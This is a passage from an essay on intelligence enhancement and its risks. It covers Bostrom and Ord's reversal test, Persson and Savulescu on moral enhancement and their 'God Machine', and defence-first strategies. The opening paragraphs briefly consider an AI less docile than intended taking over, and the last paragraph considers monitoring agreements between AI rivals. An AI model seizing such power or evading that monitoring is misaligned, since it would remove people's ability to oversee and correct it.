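Yudkowsky expected AI systems with different designs to have trouble exchanging what they had learned. In 2008, no AI developer could buy a standard database of knowledge and plug it into a new system. This barrier is lower now, since a company can train one model on another model's output. Rivals can also choose to cooperate. Engelbart observed that competing companies had shared what they learned about improving quality, and that a fairly small investment by the US Defense Department had grown into the Internet. He thought that work on how to improve was especially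 easy to share because it improves conditions for every competitor. But a company that expects only one winner may not want to improve conditions for its competitors.

Yudkowsky stressed that having the option to take over is different from using it. What happens depends on the aims of whoever has that option, or on the machine's own aims if it turns out less docile than Good required. Concentrating power therefore changes the danger that Persson and Savulescu described without removing it. If a million people can destroy a city, one of them may do it. Limiting that ability to one group leaves fewer people to worry about, but perhaps nobody who could stop them.

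### The danger of staying as we are

Many disasters happen without anyone wanting them. Ashby gave this as a reason for building his amplifier. "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding", he wrote, and it was getting out of hand. He mentioned aims that almost everybody shares, such as feeding a growing population and keeping friction between countries small. Engelbart wrote in 1962 that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than either population or output, and that solutions were becoming more urgent.

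Forty years later Engelbart was working with a network of disaster-relief organisations. After a disaster, they needed to know about the weather, the roads, local supplies and sometimes the positions of buried mines. Much of this information was on systems that couldn't easily exchange it, and the rest arrived in a chaotic stream of emails. The relief workers already had good aims, and being more altruistic wouldn't have helped them get the information they needed.

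In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that people underrate the benefits of greater intelligence because they prefer whatever they already have. They describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. In each group, about 60% chose to keep their own combination of price and reliability, and only about 6% chose the other group's.

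Bostrom and Ord test for this bias by asking people who think that more intelligence would be bad whether less would be good. Most say no. They must then think that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be quite a coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord ask them to explain it. Evolution is one possible explanation, but it adapted human brains to a world with little food and no writing. A larger brain needed more energy and made birth more dangerous, and those drawbacks matter much less now. Evolution also favours traits that help people reproduce, which don't always make their lives go well.

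An opponent might accept that more intelligence would be better and still think the transition would be too burdensome. Bostrom and Ord respond by imagining that a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage, so people take a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than people were before the contamination. It would be absurd to put more of the chemical in the water to prevent this. But if the extra intelligence is welcome then, it is hard to see why people should refuse it when the water was never contaminated.

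The story works well against a vague dislike of change, but Persson and Savulescu can answer it. Losing intelligence would make people worse at avoiding accidents without making them forget how to build the weapons they already have, while gaining it might lead to new weapons. So someone could reasonably expect a change in either direction to add to the danger without believing that the present level is ideal.

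The test also has little force against someone who only wants invention to go more slowly, because she would say yes if asked whether the opposite of faster invention would be good. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive about very large changes, because it is less surprising if the best level lies somewhere within a wide range. The test therefore gives more support to making people somewhat cleverer than to starting a loop that might multiply ability a thousandfold.

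Even so, Bostrom and Ord are right that the present isn't safe. Greater intelligence could help people stop pandemics and notice threats that nobody yet understands. If a new tool adds a 1% risk of disaster and removes a 3% risk, refusing it is more dangerous than using it. But nobody knows either number for the tools that matter most.

### Judgment and defence first

One way to reduce both dangers would be to improve judgment and defences before other abilities. The strictest version of this plan, which puts all other cognitive enhancement on hold until moral improvement has been achieved, defeats itself. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that delaying cognitive progress would also threaten moral enhancement, since researchers need that progress to find out how to do it. Persson and Savulescu agree that they can't coherently ask for such a halt. They want both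 kinds of enhancement, with some of the research going towards the moral kind. But they admit that finding techniques for moral enhancement may take too long, in which case people will get the dangerous abilities first anyway.

It may not even be possible to improve thinking and morals separately. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* argues that anyone who tries to make a person think better must also aim at certain moral goods. Honesty about evidence is perhaps one of these, since a scientist who lies to herself about her results is both a worse scientist and a worse person. This supports Harris only up to a point, because someone can be scrupulous about evidence and still use it to make a poison.

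In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) discuss the "God Machine", an imaginary supercomputer that would protect people without improving anyone. It predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to commit an atrocity. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the freedom it removes. But whoever wrote its list of atrocities would have great power, and could use it to stop people from voting for the opposition.

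More modest defences are easier to prioritise. A government can pay for vaccines and air filters before it pays for research on making viruses spread. Putting defence first is harder with a general tool, such as a program that finds software flaws for anyone who runs it. Its makers could give it to defenders a few months early. If it finds 10,000 flaws and the defenders repair 2,000 a month, they need a five-month head start to repair them all, and a three-month head start would leave 4,000 unrepaired.

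This works only while nobody else has a similar program. The makers must be far enough ahead to wait and must be willing to, which they won't be if they think they are in a total war. An agreement between rivals might help. Yudkowsky mentioned agreements that the parties would enforce by examining each other's source code or by continuous monitoring. Inspectors could probably find a new chip factory, which is huge and takes years to build, but they would have much more trouble finding a new training idea, which might fit on one page.
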